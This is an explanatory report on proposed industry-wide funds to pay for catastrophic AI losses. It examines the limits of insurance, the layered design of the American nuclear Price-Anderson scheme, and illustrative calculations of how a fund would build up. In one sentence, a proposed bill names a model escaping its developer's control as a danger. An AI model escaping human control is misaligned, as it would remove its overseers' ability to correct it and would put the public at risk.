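# Industry-wide funds for catastrophic AI losses: who pays, how that changes, and what happens when the money runs short

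## What is a loss-sharing fund for AI catastrophes, and why is one proposed?

A loss-sharing fund makes many companies in an industry pay for a catastrophe that one of them causes. The best-known example covers American nuclear power. If an accident at one reactor costs more than its operator's insurance will pay, the operators of the other reactors owe a share of the excess. No such fund exists yet for AI, but several authors have proposed one for frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They worry that an AI system might help someone release a pathogen or disable a power grid, and that the claims would then exceed both the responsible company's assets and its insurance coverage.

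Members may pay into a fund before any loss, through an advance contribution (a premium, fee or levy), or after one, through an after-loss assessment. Many designs add a public backstop, which is a commitment a government makes beforehand to pay losses above a stated amount. The government may later recover its money by charging the industry or its customers, which is called recoupment.

Ordinary insurance also spreads losses, but among different parties. An insurer collects premiums from many customers, promises each a limited sum, and risks its own capital, expecting that few will claim in the same year. In a loss-sharing fund, the companies that create the risk help cover one another's losses. A careless developer therefore puts its rivals' money at risk, which gives them a reason to care about its safety practices.

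A developer that covers losses from its own reserves does not share the risk with anyone else. OpenAI has considered insuring itself this way with part of its roughly $60 billion in investor funds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relays a Financial Times report of October 2025. Companies often do this through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a captive as "a balance sheet partition". Unless the captive buys reinsurance (insurance for insurers), its money is still the developer's own, and the company can pay no more than it could before.

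Liability law determines who owes damages, but it does not ensure that they can pay. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets owes its victims $100 billion. A court can award the whole sum, but the victims will still be at least $80 billion short. Liability also deters such a company less, because a company that can lose at most $20 billion has no financial reason to spend money on reducing a $100 billion accident to a smaller one that would still bankrupt it.

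### Layers: the developer, then the industry, then the state

Most proposals divide a large loss into layers. A layer is a band of loss that one named source pays. The bottom layer, which the responsible company or its own insurer pays, is the retention. With invented figures, an arrangement of this kind would work as follows:

| Layer | Who pays | Share of a $4 billion loss | Share of a $100 billion loss |
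|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion (the retention) | The responsible developer or its insurer | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| From $1 billion to $10 billion | The industry, through the fund | $3 billion | $9 billion |
| Above $10 billion | The state | Nothing | $90 billion |

The retention is meant to limit moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears part of the loss. The industry pays most of the bill in the smaller accident, but in the larger one, shown in the last column, it pays 9 percent and taxpayers pay 90 percent. If the state had capped its commitment at, say, $50 billion, the remaining $40 billion would be a shortfall, meaning valid claims the scheme could not pay.

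*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar tower of cover for frontier AI, but describes its proportions as illustrative. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, produced the report with insurers, academics and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Why insurers stop short of catastrophe

Insurance works best when losses are independent. A company that insures a thousand houses in a thousand towns can predict roughly how many will burn each year and cover those losses with premiums from the rest. That prediction fails if all the houses stand in one dry forest, where a single fire could burn them all. Losses that hit many policyholders at once from the same cause are called correlated losses. AI may produce many of them because unrelated businesses run the same few models. Trout and colleagues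 estimate that over 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers. A defect in one of those providers' models could affect a hospital, a bank and a law firm in the same week.

AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports a Financial Times interview with Kevin Kalinich, who works on intangible assets at the insurance broker Aon. Kalinich said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, but cannot afford a developer's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. CSIS compares this kind of exposure with terrorism, pandemics and nuclear accidents, for which private insurers have historically wanted government backing.

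Correlated losses are not the only reason AI is hard to insure. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, assessed generative AI against nine criteria that insurers have used since 1982 to judge whether they can cover a risk. According to CSIS, AI failed three of them outright. One was the maximum possible loss, which nobody can bound. Another was information asymmetry, because an insurer cannot see which models a customer runs or whether the safeguards the customer describes exist. The insurer therefore cannot charge careless customers more, and the riskiest customers have the most reason to buy.

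A fund would ease some of these problems but not others. Developers know more about one another's technology than an outside insurer does, and if the fund charges them only after a loss, nobody has to set an exact price in advance. But the members' losses could still be correlated. Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The fund might therefore send its largest bills when its members are least able to pay them.

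### The cover available in late 2026

Specialist AI policies are small, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had assembled about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. George Lewin-Smith, who heads the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would like to buy billions, but cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in describing a shortage, but the published limits support his claim.

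Older insurance policies may pay for some AI losses without mentioning them. Insurers call this silent cover, and Aon estimates that it makes up more than 90 percent of the AI risk they now insure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. It found that insurers expressly cover some losses, are silently exposed to others and exclude a third group. Silent cover is a doubtful way to pay for catastrophes because insurers have charged nothing for the risk, and insurers and policyholders may end up in court over what the policy meant.

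Insurers are also preparing to withdraw some coverage for AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard policy wording most American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS, citing The Information, notes that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI.

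Insurers have so far retreated less than these numbers suggest. A filing only gives an insurer the right to use an exclusion, and Bloomberg Law describes the actual rollout as limited. The insurer AIG says it has no plans to use the exclusion it filed. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told leading insurers that if they exclude AI, it will advise clients to look elsewhere. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a fragmented market in which some insurers exclude AI losses, some expressly cover them, and others don't mention them in their policies.

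For a disaster that kills or injures people, the wording of the exclusions matters more than their number. Cyber policies generally exclude bodily injury and physical damage, according to Digi24, a Romanian news site citing CNBC. General liability and product liability policies still cover such harm when a defective AI system causes it. The narrower of the two main exclusion forms removes cover only for claims such as defamation, while the broader one also removes cover for physical harm. If insurers widely adopt the broader form, victims of a physical catastrophe will lose one of the few existing policies that might have paid them.

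Most of these policies belong to businesses that use AI rather than to its developers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers offer comparable terms. These terms bind only the customer, so they do not prevent an injured third party from suing the developer, but they leave much of the loss with businesses whose own insurers may also be withdrawing coverage.

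Anthropic has acknowledged that its own insurance may be insufficient. It did so in its registration statement, the document that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public, which it released on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. Anthropic also says there that for a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The admission carries some weight because Anthropic knows what insurers have offered it, but it is limited evidence because it includes no estimate of either the harm or the capacity. Companies that plan to go public also commonly list a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of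 risks*.

### How large a loss might be

Trout and colleagues put the direct damage in a worst case at $100 billion, a figure that recurs in the debate. They add that such an event could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if insurers then withdrew cover and businesses stopped adopting AI. They compare this with the attacks of 11 September 2001, which by their figures cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars. Lives lost accounted for about $14 billion of that and property for about $42 billion, and most of the rest came from fear and lost activity.

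A $50 million policy would cover 0.05 percent of $100 billion in damage. OpenAI's reported cover would pay for 0.3 percent, and the most that Kalinich thinks insurers could bear for a single company would pay for 0.5 percent. A developer could pay more from its own funds, but still not enough. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about a sixth of the damage, and it recorded a large net loss in the same period, partly because of changes in the value of financial instruments. Investors may value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, but a disaster caused by its own model would depress the share price just when it needed to raise cash.

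The $100 billion figure is best read as a size to plan for, since nobody has the loss history needed to estimate its probability. It also comes from a report whose lead organisation sells AI insurance. Some people in the industry consider the report's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). The warnings about capacity are also not entirely independent of the warnings about damage, because Kalinich, whom CSIS and AI Central both quote, co-wrote the AIUC report.

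Other benchmarks are much lower or much higher. Proposed legislation on catastrophic AI harm starts at about $1 billion in damage, while Trout and colleagues use COVID-19's health-related losses of more than $10 trillion in the United States alone as a reference point for an engineered pandemic. "Catastrophe" thus covers losses that differ by a factor of about ten thousand. An industry fund could plausibly pay for the smallest in full but make only a token payment towards the largest. Bloomberg Law notes that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI causes harm on a civilisational scale. The proposals matter most for losses between a few billion dollars and perhaps a few hundred billion.

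### The objection that the market will adapt

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that concerns about whether AI losses can be insured will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They observe that many AI liabilities are already covered by policies that don't mention AI, known as silent cover, and that insurers now offer a little express cover as well. Cyber insurance began in the same way and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Abraham and Sharkey also recommend analysing AI losses in separate categories, so that difficulty in insuring one kind of liability does not cast doubt on the rest.

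This argument is persuasive for everyday losses, and the advocates of special arrangements largely agree. Trout and colleagues argue that a healthy insurance market can and should handle leaked customer data, deleted code, bad financial advice and improper refunds. They think cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate on shared data and standards. CSIS is more cautious about the precedent of cyber insurance, a market that took roughly twenty years to mature and never acquired a reliable way to verify its customers' security.

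Abraham and Sharkey, however, sort losses by kind, while the case for a fund depends on how large the losses are and whether they happen at once. Bodily injury is an insurable kind of loss even when one cause injures a hundred thousand people, but no insurer will have promised enough to pay them all. The growth of cyber insurance also does not prove that insurance would be enough. If the $16.6 billion is a year's premiums, an AI market of the same size would collect about a sixth of $100 billion a year and would owe most of that to ordinary claimants.

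If the market grows as they expect, a fund would have less to cover but would still be needed. If each developer could buy $5 billion of insurance, the retention in the example above could rise from $1 billion to $5 billion. The industry's share of a $100 billion loss would then fall from $9 billion to $5 billion, but the $90 billion above that would stay the same.

### From robots in 2017 to the bills of 2026

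The idea of a fund for harm from autonomous machines predates today's AI models. In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, asking the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for certain robots and a compensation fund for damage that no insurance covered. Manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who contributed to the fund might receive limited liability in return. The Parliament modelled this on motor insurance, where a similar fund pays the victims of uninsured drivers. The resolution did not bind the Commission, and it addressed gaps in cover for individual accidents more than a single overwhelming loss.

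Recent proposals are modeled on the schemes for nuclear reactors rather than those for cars. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance similar to the nuclear industry's, according to CSIS. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop and introduce it in stages.

Bills written specifically for AI catastrophes have so far focused on other questions. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, has drafted a model bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. It would make frontier developers strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for harm above certain thresholds, including 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. It would also void contract terms that shift this liability to customers. The bill does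 not require anyone to carry insurance, hold reserves or prove ability to pay, and it does not create a fund.

It does include a limited form of sharing. Every frontier developer in a model's "chain of development" would be liable for the whole harm, so a victim could collect from whichever of them had money, and that company could then claim contributions from the others. This would help where one company had built on another's model, but if a single company had trained the model from scratch, its rivals would owe nothing.

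Anthropic has proposed a federal bill aimed at prevention. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which draws on Politico's reporting, the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The danger would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. None of the provisions Truthout describes concerns a developer's ability to compensate victims.

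David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that a safety problem reported internally under the industry's voluntary agreement on controls could sometimes allow an insurer to refuse to cover a company's directors. That might make executives more careful, but it wouldn't add any money to compensate the injured.

There are therefore only proposals for where the money would come from. Trout and colleagues survey several, and Cristian Trout has separately suggested a programme in which the state would indemnify developers in exchange for fees.

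| Proposal | Source of money |
|---|---|
| European Parliament's compensation fund for robots (2017) | Contributions from manufacturers, programmers, owners or users |
| Mutual, an insurer that the developers it insures would own (Trout and colleagues) | Members' premiums |
| Government indemnity programme (Cristian Trout) | Developers' fees, with the state as guarantor |
| Catastrophe bonds (Trout and colleagues) | Investors in capital markets |
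| Shared residual liability (Trout and colleagues) | Charges on the rest of the industry after a loss |
| Layered federal backstop (CSIS) | Public funds above the private layers |

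## How does the nuclear industry share accident losses, and how has its funding changed?

Most AI proposals copy the nuclear scheme created by the Price-Anderson Act, the American law that determines who pays when a reactor harms the public. Congress passed it in 1957 to guarantee money for victims and to remove the threat of enormous liability for private companies. Electricity companies had been reluctant to build reactors because one severe accident could have bankrupted them and insurers would cover only a small part of the risk.

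Reactor owners must accept all liability for the nuclear damages that courts award to the public. After a severe release of radiation, they also give up most of their legal defences. In return, the law limits the total they can owe, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress.

### The layers today

Each reactor site must first carry the maximum liability insurance available, currently $500 million. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that share the risk. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. Because the Act covers nuclear accidents, all other American property and liability policies exclude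 them.

If an accident causes more than $500 million in damage, the owners of every large reactor in the country owe an equal share of the excess for each reactor. Nuclear law calls this after-loss assessment a retrospective premium. It cannot exceed about $158.0 million per reactor, and 95 reactors currently count, so the industry layer is worth:

95 reactors × $158.0 million = about $15.0 billion

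The insurance at the accident site brings the total to $15.5 billion. If a court finds that claims may exceed that sum, owners also owe a surcharge of up to 5 percent, or about $7.9 million per reactor, which can raise the total to about $16.3 billion. The industry layer consists of the owners' obligation to pay after an accident. The commission writes that this layer "contains" about $15 billion, but no account holds that money.

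Suppose a reactor accident caused the $4 billion loss used as an example earlier. Insurers would pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners would pay the remaining $3.5 billion, or $36.8 million per reactor. The law limits the charge to about $24.7 million per reactor per year, so owners would pay that much in the first year and $12.1 million in the second.

If a loss used up the whole layer, owners would pay at most $2.3 billion in total each year, so the last of the $15.0 billion would arrive in the seventh year. The yearly limit protects owners from a sudden bill, but the Congressional Research Service points out that it could also slow payments to the public. Once payouts pass 15 percent of the available funds, or a little over $2 billion, a federal court must approve a plan that sets priorities among claims.

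A $100 billion accident at one reactor would exhaust both layers and leave about $84 billion unpaid. Congress would then have to consider whether to provide more relief. The Act does not require Congress to pay any particular amount, and it does not specify where the money would come from. In 1988 Congress added the goal of "full and prompt compensation" for all claims, according to a draft report to Congress attached to the *Response Sheet* of the commission's chairman, Hanson (2021). This goal is still weaker than a public backstop. The government has not really been the third layer of the nuclear scheme for large reactors since 1982, although Trout and colleagues describe it that way.

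### From federal indemnity to industry money

In 1957 private insurers could offer only $60 million of cover. The federal government promised to pay up to $500 million more in damages on operators' behalf. The law capped liability at the combined total of $560 million, so taxpayers backed almost 90 percent of the money promised to victims.

Congress began to shift this burden to the industry in 1975 with *H.R. 8631*, which a White House memo described as a "gradual transfer of indemnification from Government to private sources". The amendments introduced the charge on all large reactors, so each new reactor added to the private cover. As that cover rose above the original $60 million, the federal share fell by the same amount. When the commission licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the two private layers together passed $560 million, and the federal indemnity for large reactors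 effectively ended.

The table leaves out the 5 percent surcharge. The 1982 charge per reactor is estimated from the other figures in its row.

| Date | Private insurance at the site | Industry layer | Federal indemnity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million |
| November 1982 | $160 million | 80 reactors × about $5 million = $400 million | None | $560 million |
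| Mid-2000s | $300 million | 103 × $95.8 million = $9.9 billion | None | $10.2 billion |
| February 2018 | $450 million | 102 × $121.3 million = $12.4 billion | None | $12.8 billion |
| October 2020 | $450 million | 94 × $131.1 million = $12.3 billion | None | $12.8 billion |
| July 2025 | $500 million | 95 × $158.0 million = $15.0 billion | None | $15.5 billion |

The biggest change came between 1982 and the mid-2000s, when the charge on each reactor rose about nineteenfold while the number of reactors grew by less than a third. The U.S. *Senate Report 109-99* gives the figures for the end of that period.

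By contrast, Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that the private insurers' pool has not substantially increased its maximum cover in real terms since 1957. Nuclear insurers have had almost seventy years to learn about the risk, they inspect the sites they cover, and the business has been profitable. Yet nearly all the growth in protection has come from the operators' obligation to cover one another's accidents. This matters for the argument that the insurance market will adapt to AI.

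Each reactor that closes reduces the industry layer by $158 million, or $166 million with the surcharge. The Congressional Research Service (2018) counted 102 reactors subject to the charge in February 2018, but only 94 were operating by October 2020. The commission raised the charge per reactor by 8 percent between those dates, but the layer still shrank slightly because of the closures.

A reactor doesn't automatically leave the scheme when it shuts down. San Onofre Unit 1 in California no longer operates but is still one of the 95 reactors that would have to pay. The commission released the closed Palisades plant in Michigan from the industry layer in December 2023, after its owner asked for an exemption, according to a notice carried by InsuranceNewsNet.

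Since 2005 the law has required the commission to adjust the charge for inflation at least every five years. The adjustment preserves the value of each owner's payment but doesn't make up for the payments lost when owners leave. In constant dollars, the 95 reactors in 2025 provide about 8 percent less than the 103 reactors in the mid-2000s did.

The latest adjustment probably explains why Trout and colleagues put the industry layer at about $13 billion instead of $15 billion. Until October 2023, the maximum charge was $131.1 million per reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023). With the surcharge, 94 reactors would have owed about $12.9 billion. Their report seems to combine this older figure with the newer figure of $500 million for private insurance.

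In 2024 Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act from the end of 2025 to the end of 2065. Reactors already in the scheme keep their cover for as long as they operate, so the expiry date matters mainly for new ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had recommended only a ten-year extension because companies were starting to deploy new reactor designs, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). In *Price-Anderson Act renewal hidden from public*, the campaign group Beyond Nuclear complained that the House of Representatives had approved the extension without a public hearing.

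Some of the new designs fit the scheme badly because reactors below 100 megawatts don't contribute to the industry layer, even when several share a site. NuScale, for example, has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in a single pool of water. Under current rules, such a plant would need at most $74 million of insurance, and the federal government would pay for further damage up to the old limit of $560 million. If small reactors replaced large ones, the industry layer would shrink and taxpayers would again bear part of the risk.

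### Three Mile Island and the untested layer

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 was the most expensive accident in the Act's history. Insurers had $140 million of cover and paid about $71 million, of which $42 million was compensation and $29 million was expenses such as legal costs. Insurance adjusters quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

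Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost far more, about $973 million over 12 years. Price-Anderson did not pay for this because it covers harm to the public. The commission has since required owners to carry separate insurance, currently at least $1.06 billion, for cleanup at their own sites.

No American accident has cost enough to reach the industry layer. From 1957 to the end of 2018, American Nuclear Insurers received claims for 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million, according to Hanson's draft. That is about the amount of coverage now required at a single site. Price-Anderson has a good record of paying moderate claims through ordinary insurance, but nobody knows whether reactor owners would pay $15 billion on time.

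The nearest thing to a test was a five-day exercise that the commission held in 2015 with South Carolina, the utility Duke Energy and other federal agencies. It exposed problems that led to several follow-up tasks concerning the Act, but the commission saw no need to change the law. An exercise can test procedures without reproducing the financial strain of a real disaster. After a severe accident, regulators might shut similar reactors, and the owners would then lose income just when they had to pay their share of the losses.

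The draft also concludes that the two layers would cover most accidents that engineers consider possible, but that a few very unlikely ones would cost more. The 2011 Fukushima accident, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation and the government had to help pay, shows how high the costs can be. The draft puts the damage above $200 billion, which appears to include cleanup. The Congressional Research Service, citing media reports, puts harm to the public alone at more than $90 billion.

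A similar American accident would trigger the industry charge three times, once for each damaged reactor. The limit on liability would then be $47.8 billion, and owners would owe almost $500 million for each reactor they had. If the loss were $90 billion, at least $42 billion would be left for Congress to consider.

### Is the liability limit a subsidy?

Critics argue that the liability limit is an unjustified subsidy because it spares reactor owners the cost of insuring against their worst accidents. Taxpayers would fund that subsidy if Congress paid for the damage above the limit; otherwise, the victims would bear the cost.

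The value of the subsidy depends heavily on how often severe accidents happen. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 accidents that damage a reactor's core causes $100 billion in harm, $83.7 billion of it above the limit. A government-commissioned study from 1975 estimated that a single reactor would suffer core damage once in 20,000 years of operation. At that rate, the subsidy would be worth about $42,000 per reactor per year.

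Insurers were less optimistic. Trout recounts a 1981 study that inferred from their premiums that they expected core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. At that rate, the subsidy would be worth about $2.1 million per reactor per year, nearly twice the average premium for a single-reactor site. A 1992 review of accident data found the insurers' estimate more accurate than the official one. The subsidy calculation still depends on an invented figure for the share of accidents that become catastrophes, and experience offers little help in choosing a better one.

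The Act's supporters reply that it gives victims an assured source of compensation, perhaps sooner than ordinary lawsuits would, at little cost to taxpayers. Trout and colleagues add that the scheme has earned the government a modest amount. But these results come from a period without a very large accident, so they don't show how much one would cost taxpayers.

A stronger defence of the Act is that victims can collect more under it than they could otherwise. An operator with $5 billion in assets and no other cover could pay at most $5 billion, whereas the scheme provides up to $16.3 billion for victims of an accident at one reactor. This is a good argument for making the industry share losses, but it does not show that the limit on liability is necessary. Congress could keep the charge on all reactors and still hold the responsible owner liable for the remaining losses.

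Supporters would answer that nobody would build reactors on those terms. The nuclear industry still considers the liability limit necessary for any new American reactor. If it is, the limit must be worth a lot to the companies it protects, which supports the critics who call it a subsidy. The question is then whether the country gets enough in return.

### What carries over to AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes copying the main legal rules of the nuclear system. Frontier developers would be liable, without proof of fault, for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Nobody else would be liable for these events. The law would cap how much developers owed and require them to carry insurance. Victims would then know whom to sue, and insurers would know the most they could lose.

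These rules do not depend on anything specific to reactors, so they could work for AI, though perhaps not with the same cap. Trout suggests that a cap far above $200 billion (about twelve times the nuclear limit for an accident at one reactor) would lead developers to do less without making them more careful. He leaves the government to cover the part that no private company can insure.

Nuclear operators also monitor one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Much of the institute's leverage comes from a separate mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers the operators' own property and requires its members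 to belong to the institute. The Price-Anderson charge may add to the peer pressure, but operators pay the same for a well-run reactor as for a badly run one.

An AI fund would have trouble matching the nuclear industry's number of contributors. If five frontier developers had to provide the same $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion. The largest might manage that, since $3 billion is less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. But the developer that caused the disaster might be bankrupt, and the fund would then lose a fifth of its money, whereas the nuclear layer would lose about 1 percent if the owner of one reactor failed to pay. Equal charges also make more sense for 95 large reactors than for AI developers that differ widely in size and products.

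An AI fund's small membership would also make it harder to repeat the nuclear industry's shift from public to private funding. The federal indemnity ended partly because dozens of new reactors joined the scheme. An AI fund could not rely on dozens of new frontier developers joining, so if the state carried most of the risk at first, it could withdraw only by charging existing developers more.

A reactor has a licence, an owner and an address, so the commission knows who must pay and can make insurance a condition of operating. Software is harder to track, especially when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical values that anyone with suitable computers can use to run it. The developer cannot then recall the copies or control what others build with them.

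Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives people false health information, the local company's liability may be fairly clear, but what the American company owes is unsettled. A fund would need rules for whom to charge in such cases. It would also have to decide which developers are large enough to join. A fixed threshold could become outdated as smaller models improved, much as the 100-megawatt rule leaves out new kinds of reactor.

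Nuclear power and AI also differ in how much harm they could do. A reactor contains a known amount of radioactive material, and engineers can estimate how far it might spread. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for AI. If an AI system helped someone cause a pandemic as costly as the $10 trillion example cited earlier, a fund the size of the nuclear scheme would cover less than 0.2 percent of the loss.

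Nuclear law has a workable way to count accidents, because each damaged reactor triggers a separate charge. An AI fund would have to decide whether a faulty model that harmed 10,000 businesses in a week had caused one accident or 10,000. If it counted one, a single maximum charge would have to cover all the victims. If it counted 10,000, each loss might be too small to reach the industry layer, leaving the developer and its insurers to pay for everything.

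The United States belongs to an international convention on nuclear damage, but the convention would add only about $57 million to the money available for an American accident. Tran expects AI harm to cross borders much more often than nuclear harm, since companies develop, train and deploy the same system in different countries. An American AI fund modelled on Price-Anderson would have to specify whether it paid victims abroad, and it could not easily charge a foreign developer whose model had harmed people in the United States.

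## How would money collected in advance build up?

The owners of American reactors pay nothing into their industry layer until an accident happens. AI developers could instead pay an advance contribution every year, so that a fund already held money when disaster struck. The balance would follow a simple rule:

Next year's fund = this year's fund + interest + contributions − claims

Suppose that five developers each pay 1 percent of their yearly AI revenue into such a fund. All the figures are invented.

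| Developer | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A | $80 billion | $800 million |
| B | $60 billion | $600 million |
| C | $40 billion | $400 million |
| D | $15 billion | $150 million |
| E | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Total | $200 billion | $2 billion |

The developers pay at the end of each year, and the fund earns 4 percent a year on what it already holds. It has $2 billion after the first payment. That sum earns $80 million over the next year, so the second payment brings the balance to $4.08 billion. The third brings it to $6.24 billion. If revenue stays flat and nobody claims, the ninth payment takes the fund past $20 billion, to $21.2 billion. The developers will have paid $18 billion of that, and the rest is interest.

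In the layered arrangement described earlier, the industry paid for losses between $1 billion and $10 billion. The fund could cover that whole $9 billion layer after five payments. If a $4 billion loss happened in the fourth year, the fund would owe $3 billion of it and would end the year with:

$6.24 billion + $0.25 billion + $2.00 billion − $3.00 billion = $5.49 billion

A $100 billion loss in the same year would use up all $8.49 billion and leave the industry layer about $500 million short. Saving the full $100 billion at this rate would take about 28 years.

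Real funds also have running costs, and their investments sometimes lose money. ELINI, a Brussels insurer that covers the liability of nuclear companies, earned €52.2 million in premiums from 2019 to 2023 and paid almost nothing in claims, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024). It spent €14.9 million of the premiums on expenses, and its investments lost about €1.6 million in each of the last two years. A fund taking in $2 billion a year would probably spend a much smaller share on administration, but the steady 4 percent in the example is still optimistic.

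### A levy that built a surplus

The United States has paid for vaccine injuries through a levy since 1988. Families of injured children had sued the makers of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and all but one of the companies left the market, according to CBS News' *Vaccine court* (2025). Vaccines ran short, and Congress partly shielded manufacturers from lawsuits and created a programme to compensate injured people. Congress funded the programme by taxing each vaccine it covers, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs*, an overview by the health policy organisation KFF.

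The tax is $0.75 for each disease that a dose prevents, according to HRSA (2025), the federal agency that runs the programme, so a dose of a vaccine against three diseases is taxed at $2.25. The fund receives less than the tax raises because the Treasury first subtracts the income tax it loses because of the tax, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Internal Revenue Code*.

The vaccine injury programme has paid out billions of dollars, yet its fund held about $4.6 billion in investments on 30 September 2024, according to the federal investment report *Vaccine Injury Trust Fund* (2024). A small charge on a product sold in very large numbers can therefore pay a steady stream of claims and still leave a surplus.

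This kind of saving suits vaccine injuries much better than AI catastrophes, because vaccine injuries are rare, happen separately, and have legal limits on some of the payments. For example, a family receives $250,000 for a death, so $4.6 billion would pay for about 18,000 deaths. On the same terms, an AI disaster that killed 100,000 people would cost $25 billion in death benefits alone, and the claims would all arrive at once.

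A surplus also doesn't prove that a levy is the right size. In July 2026 Representative Lloyd Doggett introduced a bill that would raise the tax to $2.20 and allow the programme to cover more vaccines, including those for COVID-19 and shingles. It would also require officials to estimate what they need to reduce backlogs, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9672*. The law currently caps the fund's spending on federal administration at $9.5 million a year. Some of the $4.6 billion may therefore be money for claims the programme has been slow to decide, or for injuries from vaccines it doesn't yet cover.

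### Why fast growth may not close the gap

A levy on revenue raises more as the industry grows. If the five developers' revenue doubled every year, they would pay $2 billion, $4 billion and $8 billion in the first three years, and the fund would then hold $14.3 billion, compared with $6.24 billion if revenue stayed flat. It would pass $20 billion with the fourth payment rather than the ninth.

Doubling is slower than recent growth. Trout and colleagues report that businesses' spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025 and seemed likely to accelerate in 2026. However, the developers in the example are large by the standards of 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of that year would have produced a contribution of only $163 million.

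But the possible loss grows too. Developers earn more partly because more businesses run their models, and this wider use makes correlated losses larger. The models are also becoming more capable. Trout and colleagues point out that the worst incidents have progressed from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

Suppose that the worst plausible loss starts at $100 billion and doubles each year along with revenue.

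| After the payment in year | Fund, flat revenue | Share of a $100 billion loss | Fund, doubling revenue | Possible loss | Share of that loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.0 billion | 2.0% | $2.0 billion | $100 billion | 2.0% |
| 2 | $4.1 billion | 4.1% | $6.1 billion | $200 billion | 3.0% |
| 3 | $6.2 billion | 6.2% | $14.3 billion | $400 billion | 3.6% |
| 4 | $8.5 billion | 8.5% | $30.9 billion | $800 billion | 3.9% |

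After three years, the growing industry has saved more than twice as much money as the flat one but can cover only a little over half as large a share of the loss. Waiting longer would never raise that share above about 4.2 percent, because savings from earlier years are always small compared with the latest payment. To match the 6.2 percent that the flat industry reaches in year three, developers in the growing industry would have to contribute 1.7 percent of revenue from the start.

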